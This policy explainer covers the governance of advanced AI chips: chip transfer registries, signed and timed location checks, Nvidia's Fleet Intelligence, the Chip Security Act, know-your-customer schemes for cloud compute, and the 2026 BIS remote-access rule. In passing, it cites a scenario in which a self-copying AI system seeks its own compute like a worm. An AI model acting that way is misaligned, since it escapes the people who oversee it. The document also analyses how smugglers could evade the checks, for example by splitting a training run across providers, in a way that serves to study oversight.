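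Staffing was a further obstacle, since in 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist therefore proposed a leaner alternative to the registry, one that BIS could introduce with its existing powers and budget. An owner would have to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location over three months, if a foreign place or company was involved. The notice would list each item's serial number, new owner and new site, and would be due by the end of the following month. A move between two buildings of the same company would count, but a loan or lease would not count as a change of ownership.

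Under the draft, the earlier owner would make the report, without the buyer's confirmation that OHGOOD relies on to catch false reports. The threshold of 100 also lets small orders go unreported, which Grunewald and Fist gave as a reason to distrust manual checks. The draft would be quick to introduce, but its records would need more outside testing than a full register's.

Some of that testing could come from insiders. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward people who report export violations. Their model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Foreign citizens would qualify too, so a warehouse manager in Malaysia could earn a large sum by revealing that a reseller and its customer had agreed on a false story, which reconciliation would miss.

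The 2025 paper proposed using the chips themselves for routine location checks. A chip designer would add location verification by updating the firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. Owners would verify their chips within a month of shipment and regularly afterwards. If a notable batch went missing, the designer would investigate and inform BIS.

### Timing a signed reply

Location verification combines attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the chip's distance:

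distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark.

The neocloud near Kuala Lumpur would be about 310 km from a landmark in Singapore. Light in a glass fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so an honest reply would take at least 3 milliseconds. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply in under 13 milliseconds would rule out mainland China and Hainan. This limit is based on the full speed of light because a cheat might send the signal by radio, which travels through air almost that fast. The neocloud's chips would therefore have about 10 milliseconds to spare for network detours and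 signing.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves nothing about its location, since a nearby chip could wait before answering. Relaying the traffic through another country doesn't help a smuggler, because the relay doesn't have the chip's key. It must pass each number on to the real chip and wait for the signature, which makes the reply slower. An ordinary network "ping" without a signature would show only that some machine was nearby.

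Near a border, the method needs more precision than most networks can provide. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so to rule out China, a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within all their circles, but an inspector is still better for a data centre at the border.

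*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location checks as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. Once the landmarks are running, each additional check of a chip costs almost nothing. Software could check the whole register weekly, which would make sampling unnecessary, at least for the chips that reply.

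### No reply, or a false one

Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks reveal little about chips during shipping and storage, when they are switched off and easy to divert. This gap could be large, since Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running.

A chip can miss a reply for innocent reasons, so the registry's staff could respond by starting a procedure with a deadline based on the chip's last reported state. A chip in a warehouse might have 90 days to appear online, while one that had replied every day for a year might have a week. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar approach, with timed replies as the routine check and a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

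A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. An auditor can direct a video tour of the data centre by phone and ask to see a particular rack, but the owner may have staged the room or may be sending AI-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections, which cost the most, for high-risk exports.

A false reply is worse than no reply, and whoever physically has the chip is most able to produce one. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could put it on a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would reply promptly while the chip itself ran in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. A firmware flaw might be far more damaging, since one method could work on thousands of chips.

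Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than completely tamper-proof. Tamper-evident hardware may not stop an attack, but the attack leaves traces that an inspector can find. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. This standard needs inspectors, which is a good reason to keep some of the random physical checks from 2023. Without them, the owner of a chip with an extracted key could pass every electronic check for years. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering among the unsolved research problems, especially when the attacker is a state.

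### Fleet Intelligence

The largest system of this kind in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025 to help data-centre managers watch for overheating, power spikes and mismatched software. Customers install an open-source program on their servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program reads data from the chips without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia's online service. Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. For the two newer generations, it also checks signed statements about the hardware's identity and configuration.

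The lack of attestation for Hopper chips is a drawback because most of the smuggling reports that Grunewald and Fist collected up to 2025 concerned H100s. It will matter less as Blackwell and Rubin chips make up more of the stock.

At first, customers could choose whether to install the program. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. By November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the program.

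Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. That is fewer than half the chips in a single one-gigawatt Rubin data centre, though the new requirement should increase coverage. The tool is meant to help BIS inspectors establish which chips a neocloud has and where they are. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

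Nvidia hasn't published a timetable, the penalties for refusing, or the method it will use to confirm locations during a BIS inspection. An earlier version of its tracking software estimated location partly from network delay. The method matters because a signed and timed reply is evidence even when the customer is dishonest, while a location reported by the customer's own software is only the customer's claim. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool. The total of 100,000 chips measures how widely customers have installed the software, not how many diversions it would catch.

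A buyer in Shenzhen with smuggled chips will not install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia would notice only if it knew which chips each neocloud was supposed to have and looked for the missing ones. Its sales records give it part of that list, but many chips pass through server builders and resellers first. A complete chip registry would supply the rest, so Fleet Intelligence and the registry would each make the other more useful. People also dispute whether a seller should check its own customers.

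### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would have given the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on restricted AI chips, and would have required exporters to tell BIS when a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The House Rules Committee later published a substitute text that gives periodic on-site audits as an example.

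The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

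On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act to the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, Eastland reported the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for the last half century, so the Act was likely to become law soon.

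The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Because the bill would allow either kind of mechanism, the department could insist on signed and timed replies or accept regular counts by the owner's staff, which are easier to cheat, and much of the law's effect would depend on that choice.

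### Is tracking infeasible or dangerous?

Chipmakers and some commentators opposed the bill from the start. An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) expects smugglers to disable tracking or route signals through proxies, and honest American firms to bear the cost of unproven systems and false alarms. Hoefer also warns that a tracking system would be a target for hackers and might reveal the locations of sensitive sites.

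Nvidia has changed its position and now requires tracking of its own customers, so it is hard to maintain that tracking can't work at scale. This doesn't settle whether tracking works against someone who is trying to cheat, because Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who chose it. Proxies are a serious problem for a system that relies on internet addresses, but they can only delay a signed and timed reply. A smuggler can disable the tracking, but the registry's staff would then see that the chip had stopped replying, and its last recorded owner would have to explain why.

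Nvidia's objection in August 2025 was to kill switches, a different feature that some policymakers had suggested for disabling chips remotely. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), and argued that hackers would find and use them. That is a good argument against remote shutdown, since an attacker who gained control of the switch could stop data centres around the world.

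This objection is much weaker against a location check. Fleet Intelligence can't turn off a GPU or change how it behaves, and customers can inspect its code, as Jacobs notes. The method Grunewald and Fist describe would give the chip designer only a rough location, and only when the owner chose to prove it. But any software on a server can have flaws, and a central list of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. Location checks could also be combined with an off switch over time. O'Gara and colleagues discuss "geolocking", which would disable chips in prohibited places, so an owner who accepts location checks today may reasonably want a legal guarantee that they won't later be used to disable chips.

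The burden on honest firms should be compared with that of other ways a government might respond to smuggling. It might carry out more inspections in person, which timed replies would partly replace. It might also restrict sales to whole countries, as the Commerce Department said on 17 November 2026 that it would do for Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur would probably rather install a program than lose its supply of chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could make country-wide restrictions less necessary, because a government could see where the chips had gone.

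Hoefer's strongest objection is that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore may be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and the signed reply would be the same in both cases.

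## How would a cloud customer be verified before getting compute?

To tell those two renters in Singapore apart, somebody has to find out who they are, and the company that rents out the GPU is in the best position to ask. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed procedure adapted from the checks that American banks make on their customers. Under this scheme, which is still a proposal, every customer could get a light check, while anyone using enough compute to train a leading model would go through a much fuller one.

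### From application to access

For the fuller check, a company would first hand over its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider would then look the company up in government registries, because documents alone are easy to fake. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were already claiming to generate convincing photos of fake identity cards, and similar tools might produce business papers. Another reason to insist on a real legal entity behind each account, according to Egan and Heim, is that an AI system trying to copy itself, like a computer worm, might seek its own compute.

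The provider would next identify the customer's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company and anyone who exercises substantial control over it. Without the substantial control test, a company split equally among five investors would have no beneficial owners, because each would hold only 20%. For each beneficial owner, the provider would record full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number.

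Those details make the next step, screening, more reliable, since many people can share a name. The provider would check the company and its owners against the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The government would also write a "high-risk" profile, and the provider would report any customer who fitted it. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include unclear funding, large data flows to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Another is a director who currently holds a post at a research institution in a country of concern. Many harmless academics would also fit that description, which is a good reason for the profile to trigger a report and not an automatic refusal.

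Above the threshold, the provider would also ask what the compute is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it. The provider can't easily confirm the answers, but it can compare them with how the compute is later used.

Egan and Heim expect most of these checks to happen before the first job starts. A customer who wants thousands of linked chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order in advance. For customers who buy compute bit by bit, the provider would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the check, the provider would cut off access. After the check, the provider would keep watching for a bigger contract, or for signs that a customer who said it would only run finished models was training one. It would also record every approval and refusal for investigators to consult.

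Egan and Heim first suggested a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They soon supported a higher threshold in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), which backed 10^26 FLOP, the figure in that year's US executive order on AI. The Singapore start-up with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach it, while the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using by the end of 2025 could reach it in under two days. Regulators already know about OpenAI, so the check would be most useful for finding a large customer that nobody has heard of.

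### What a provider can learn without reading the customer's work

From the hourly bill, a provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The other three numbers are on the bill. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, the start-up's 1,000 chips would do about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, or 1% of the threshold.

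This method gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the customer may have divided the hours among many jobs. Egan and Heim note that a developer's trial runs and refinements can bring its total compute to between two and four times that of the training run. A customer billed for 10^26 FLOP might therefore have used only a quarter of that to train its model. The estimate is good enough for deciding whom to question, but it doesn't prove that anyone has crossed a limit on training.

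A provider can't tell from a bill alone whether a customer is training a model or running one. Heim and Egan list several signs that a provider could observe from outside the customer's software. During training, many chips constantly exchange data with one another but send little to the outside world. A chatbot sends a steady stream of short replies to many internet addresses, and its traffic tends to dip at night. In six interviews, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of data to keep their machines working well.

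Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues describe one set of classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, based on more than 3,000 jobs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 ordinary large jobs and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, 50 innocent customers would face questions or a report to the government. Heim and colleagues would therefore ask customers to declare what they are doing, use the software to check the declarations, and have staff follow up unclear cases. A customer could disguise a training run, but usually only by making it slower and more expensive.

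A provider can't tell which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip to keep even the provider from seeing this material. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it needs more development.

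These limits determine how well a provider could fill the four roles that Heim and colleagues assign to it:

- As a **securer**, it protects customers' models from theft. Ordinary data-centre security is probably enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against a hostile state.
- As a **record keeper**, it stores identities and usage, so that investigators can trace who built a system that later caused harm. Providers already hold most of these records.
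- As a **verifier**, it compares what customers declare with what they do. It can confirm identity and the amount of compute fairly well, and the type of work less well.
- As an **enforcer**, it limits or closes an account. It can do this within minutes, but it can't block one particular model without looking inside the customer's work.

### One training run, two providers

All of this assumes the provider can see everything the customer does. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At Nebius's October 2026 price, the run would cost about $310 million. Heim and Egan's example of 48,000 H100s for 60 days is the same amount of work. Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip gives about 38,000.

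Suppose the customer rents 16,000 chips from each of two providers. Both apply Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

| Day | Each provider's total | Warning from that total | Combined total | Warning from the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | None | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50% |
| 72 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | None | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 80% |
| 90 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50% | 10^26 FLOP | Threshold reached |

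Working alone, each provider would get its first warning on the day the customer finishes the run. With three providers, none would get a warning. If the providers compared orders when they signed the contracts, they would see before the run began that the customer had ordered 32,000 chips in total.

Heim and colleagues suggest tracking how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total used so far. That would catch a customer who used 32,000 chips at one provider for 45 days and then moved the half-trained model to another. It would help less if the customer split the training between two providers at the same time, because each provider would see only 16,000 chips, which would take 180 days to reach the threshold.

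Splitting a run has drawbacks, since the two sites must keep exchanging updates over a slower connection. Heim and colleagues also argued in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to hide a next-generation model, because each generation took roughly ten times as much compute as the last. That argument applies to a model far above the threshold, but two providers are enough for one that only just reaches it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Seven such clusters would be enough here, and each provider would see less than a sixth of the work.

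A limit on capacity is harder to avoid. The BIS rule of November 2026 applies to Chinese-owned customers starting at about 750 H100s, so a customer who wanted to stay below that threshold at every provider would need 43 providers.

### Three ways to organise the checks

The simplest arrangement is for each provider to check its own customers. Nobody has to build anything new, and no central body learns who is buying compute from whom. But a customer with five providers has to send its owners' passport details to all of them and go through five checks. Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, estimates that such checks cost global banks tens of thousands of dollars per counterparty a year. If a compute check cost $50,000, it would be a trivial part of a $310 million training run but about 1.5% of the start-up's $3.2 million rental, and considerably more if several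 providers repeated it.

Separate checks also give a dishonest customer several chances. If each provider detects 90% of shell companies and the providers' mistakes are independent, a shell company that applies to five of them has a 41% chance of getting past at least one. It would probably start with the provider known to be least careful.

In a second arrangement, providers share one verified file on each customer. One team, ideally a good one, verifies every customer, and the shell company's chance of passing falls to 10%. But if it does pass, every provider accepts it. An honest company that the team wrongly rejects can no longer turn to a competing provider.

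A file of customer identities alone wouldn't expose a run split between two providers, because each would correctly conclude that its customer was legitimate. The providers would also have to share how many chips each customer had booked. Because they are competitors, sharing this information could break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim point out that American regulators accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and they suggest official guidance or a new law to cover compute. Heim and Egan add that providers could report to the government instead of each other.

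Providers can reveal less about their customers by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers compare customer lists and learn only which names appear on both. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' tax numbers with a secret key, and then each scrambles the other's list again. A customer on both lists has the same doubly scrambled code on each, and neither provider can tell whom the other's remaining codes belong to. Heim and Egan would use the method to find customers who are near the threshold at one provider and also buy a lot of compute elsewhere. The method finds a customer only if they give both providers the same number. Someone who rents through two shell companies would give two different numbers, so the comparison should also cover beneficial owners.

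Sharing information with a government raises its own privacy problem when the customer is foreign. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that a group of French AI experts objected to American plans for cloud checks, saying they threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. The paper suggests that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. The cloud company would only confirm that the report exists.

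The third arrangement is a reusable credential. An accredited verifier would check the customer once and issue a signed digital statement, which the customer could show to any provider. The provider would confirm the signature and check that the verifier hadn't withdrawn the statement. This could be the most private of the three arrangements, because the provider wouldn't see any passports, and the statement might say only that the verifier has identified all the owners and found none of them on a sanctions list.

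That privacy makes it harder to detect a run split between providers. Two providers could each accept a valid credential from the same customer without learning about the other. To add up the customer's compute, the verifier would have to log every use of the credential, and it would then know as much as the keeper of a shared file. Credentials also go out of date when a company changes hands, so providers would need to check throughout the contract that the credential hasn't been withdrawn. And if customers choose and pay their verifier, some will look for a lenient one.

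| | Each provider checks alone | Providers share a file | Customer carries a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the identity documents | Every provider the customer uses | The keeper of the file, and providers with access | The verifier |
| Number of full checks | One per provider | One, plus anything a provider repeats | One, plus renewals |
| Result of wrongly passing a customer | Access to one provider | Access to all of them | Access to all that accept the credential |
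| Is a split run visible? | No | Yes, if the file includes bookings | Only if the verifier logs each use |

A shared file with bookings is the strongest of the three options for enforcing a compute threshold. A credential would be enough for a rule that depended only on who the customer is. A government could also combine the two, with credentials for everyone and shared bookings for the few customers near the threshold.

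### Shared files in finance

India has the largest working example. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's financial markets regulator, created KYC registration agencies, which are companies registered with SEBI to store investors' identity records. Business Today (2024) listed five. IFSCA (2024), the regulator of India's international finance centres, explains that the agencies connect to one another and to the brokers and funds that use them. The first agency to register, CDSL Ventures, now has more than 100 million records, according to Angel One's *CDSL Ventures Crosses 10 Crore KYC Records Milestone*.

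An investor's first broker checks and uploads the documents, and the agency then compares the details with official databases. The *KYC Infographic* from AMFI, the association of Indian mutual funds, explains the three possible results. If the record is "validated", the next broker or fund can download it without asking for the documents again. If it is "registered", the investor has to submit documents to each new fund, because the agency couldn't confirm them at the source. If it is "on hold", the investor can't make transactions until somebody fixes the problem.

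In 2024, about 73% of nearly 110 million investors had valid records, and another 12% couldn't operate their accounts, according to Business Standard. That May, the funds' association reported that 3% of mutual fund accounts were on hold. The two counts cover different things, but even 3% is a lot of people, and many were on hold only because they hadn't confirmed a phone number or linked two government records. NSE, one of India's main stock exchanges, told brokers that clients whose June 2026 records were on hold could not trade.

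The agencies have also had trouble keeping records current. SEBI's *Consultation paper for simplification of client on-boarding* acknowledged that no rule explicitly required brokers to tell the agency when a client closed an account. An agency might therefore keep sending a client's new details to a firm the client had left. SEBI announced new rules on 25 November 2026, which take effect on 24 December. Brokers will have five working days to report a closed account, and the agency will then have two to cut the link between broker and client, according to NDTV Profit's *No More Repeat KYC?*. Each record will also show which details the agency has verified. A compute provider would want the same, since an agency might have verified a company's address but not its owners.

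Under SEBI rules from September 2025, an agency that closes must transfer all its records to another agency. Business Standard's *Sebi issues rules to surrender KRA registration to protect investor records* gives the deadline as 60 days.

The other large example, Swift's KYC Registry, is closer to what compute providers would need because its records describe institutions. Swift opened it in 2014 for banks that handle payments for one another. About 6,000 or 7,700 institutions use it, according to two different counts in Swift's *KYC Registry*. Each bank uploads its own data and documents for free, and pays a standard fee for each set of records it opens. It also decides which other banks may see its records, so it has some of the control that a customer would have with a credential, although Swift keeps the file.

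Swift's staff check that documents in English, French, Spanish and Dutch are complete and current, and that the data match them. The registry publishes documents in other languages without this check, and validates only an English translation, if there is one. A similar gap would matter a great deal for compute, because many of the difficult cases would involve documents in Chinese.

Swift surveyed users while the registry was still growing and found that they spent, on average, 45% less time checking another bank. Swift also said that the registry held more than 80% of the information they needed. Both figures come from the registry's operator, and they measure convenience rather than whether banks caught more criminals.

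Neither system takes responsibility away from the firm that relies on it. In 2019 the broker DSP Merrill Lynch asked SEBI whether it could accept a client whom an agency had marked as verified, even though some documents were missing or out of date. AZB & Partners' *SEBI Informal Guidance in the Matter of DSP Merrill Lynch Limited* (2019) reports that SEBI said no and told the broker that it had final responsibility. The agency can also face action under SEBI's *KYC (Know Your Client) Registration Agency Regulations* (2011), but for offences such as breaking the rules or refusing to cooperate with an inspection. Before Swift's registry opened, Euromoney's *Swift reveals documentation to be included on KYC register* reported that banks would remain liable for accuracy and would therefore have to double-check everything.

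This limits the savings, because a compute provider that remained liable would use a shared file to collect documents quickly but would still want to judge a risky customer for itself. If the law released the provider from liability, the provider would save more money but have less reason to care whether the file was right. For the few customers near the threshold, keeping the provider liable seems better, because checking them again costs little compared with the value of their contracts.

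Neither registry is designed to add up what a customer buys, so copying either one exactly would leave the split run undetected. India's agencies also depend on national databases of taxpayers and residents, and a compute verifier would have no equivalent database covering the owners of a foreign company.

### Shell companies, resellers and informal rental

Shell companies can defeat any of the three arrangements if their paperwork is in order. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners to the Treasury from January 2024 would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider can't rely on that register to identify who owns an American shell company. The provider can still ask where the money comes from and refuse a customer who won't explain. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced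 due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners. Egan and Heim would add spot checks by a government team, which is practical only because so few companies buy compute on this scale.

A reseller's paperwork may be honest and still not identify the user, because the reseller might rent 16,000 chips in its own name and pass them on to customers the provider never meets. Egan and Heim would have the provider investigate anyone who sublets. A US rule proposed in January 2024 would have gone further by requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their own customers. Providers would also have had to report large training runs that they or their resellers learned of. Resellers have a commercial reason to resist, since a provider that knows who their customers are could approach those customers directly. An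 independent compute intermediary could solve this by receiving the names from the reseller and telling the provider only whether each customer had passed verification.

Some owners rent out chips through private deals or online marketplaces without asking who the renter is. These chips are often scattered, which makes them a poor substitute for a large cluster, though Scher and Thiergart's warning about distributed training suggests that scattering will become less of an obstacle. Egan and Heim propose that investigators search the dark web for people secretly reselling large amounts of compute, and that the government pay employees who report violations. Heim and colleagues would make a provider's supply of new AI chips depend on whether it checks its customers. An owner with enough chips could ignore that condition until the hardware needed replacing.

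## What must chip sellers and data centres already find out about users?

Some of these checks are already compulsory for companies that supply or run advanced AI chips outside the United States. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the best chips could often rent them in a third country. Sellers must now find out who uses the data centres they supply, and the data centres must find out who owns their customers. The duties apply to large amounts of compute going to companies from certain countries, so they don't cover most cloud customers.

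### When a sale needs a licence

A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the seller has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, listed companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is listed if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can need a licence without being certain.

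The total is the sum of the TPP of the chips that listed companies can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824 and one more takes the total over the threshold. An article in the National Law Review (2026) gives figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units under the threshold | Fewest units over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
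| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

The threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips, so a company could keep 757 H100s for years without reaching it. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year and cost roughly $30 million at Nebius's October 2026 price. That much compute is enough for serious research, but it is only about a tenth of Heim and Egan's threshold for the fuller customer check.

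BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so a provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips between them. These are sites connected by physical or digital networks so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose a provider gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Finland and another 400 in Spain. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the provider's suppliers need a licence. If the sites run independently, each counts as 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

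Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't make clear whether a provider must combine the computing power it rents to separate customers. For example, a data centre might rent 500 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese companies, which is 7.9 million TPP per customer but 15.8 million together. A cautious provider would combine them, since the threshold refers to access for "companies" in the plural.

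One large customer can also affect a data centre's whole supply of chips. The Singapore start-up with a parent in Shanghai, for example, would take its European neocloud over the threshold by renting 1,000 H100s. On a literal reading, once the neocloud passes the threshold, its suppliers need a licence to send any more advanced chips to the data centre, even if the new chips are for a German hospital.

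### What the seller has to ask

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a note to the new regulation says that a seller must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's KYC checks to show that it lacked knowledge. A server builder that sells to a neocloud therefore has to collect the neocloud's findings before shipping and keep them in case BIS asks for them.

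The data centre must find out whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. BIS wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in the National Law Review article). This check is wider than the test for a licence, which depends on the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent. If a Shanghai fund owned 30% of a Singaporean customer, the data centre would have to find and record the stake, but the stake wouldn't necessarily make the fund the customer's ultimate parent. Holland & Knight read the note as extending the term "parent" to cover control as well as ownership, so a fund that could appoint most of the directors might count as a parent.

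If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence. This significantly changes the seller's incentives. A rule based on knowledge normally gives a seller some reason not to ask awkward questions, but now a seller that doesn't ask has no evidence to show BIS. The presumption also applies when an honest data centre rents to a reseller and can't get the reseller's customer list.

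The checks may also have to cover the customers of a data centre's customers. BIS counts compute as being "for" a listed company if a customer from elsewhere uses it to train models for that company, to take part in such training, or to provide models to it. Suppose a Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s and sells the use of its model to a bank in Shanghai. The data centre's ownership check would find nothing wrong, yet the arrangement might still need a licence. To find this out, the server builder would need information about the developer's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that many existing contracts don't give data centres the right to ask for that information.

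Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that new contracts require customers to declare what they use the compute for, including any model training, and to agree not to resell it to listed companies. The contracts would also let the data centre audit customers and cut them off. The data centre would keep a running total of TPP (total processing performance) for each group of related customers across linked sites.

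### After the chips arrive

The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts giving a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved. Whoever holds the chips needs a licence, whether or not they took part in the original sale. A seller that ships without a licence must tell the buyer in writing about this requirement and about BIS's guidance on knowing one's customers.

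Data centres that were already serving listed companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then isn't enough. A data centre that continues without a licence would "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS only 29 days to correct any problems before the deadline. One problem is that the deadline applies to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of compute, a term the rule doesn't define. It probably means 12 million TPP.

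A separate, older control can apply well below that level. BIS now says that a 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China also covers a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. A Chinese customer using 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre would be using less than 1 million TPP but would still exceed the 50% limit. The Singapore start-up could rent 700 H100s and stay below the new threshold, but the data centre would need at least 1,400 to keep the start-up within the 50% limit.

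### Five countries and a monthly report

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor could not. The remote-access control still applies to Microsoft, so it would need a licence to let a Chinese company use 1,000 H100s in that data centre.

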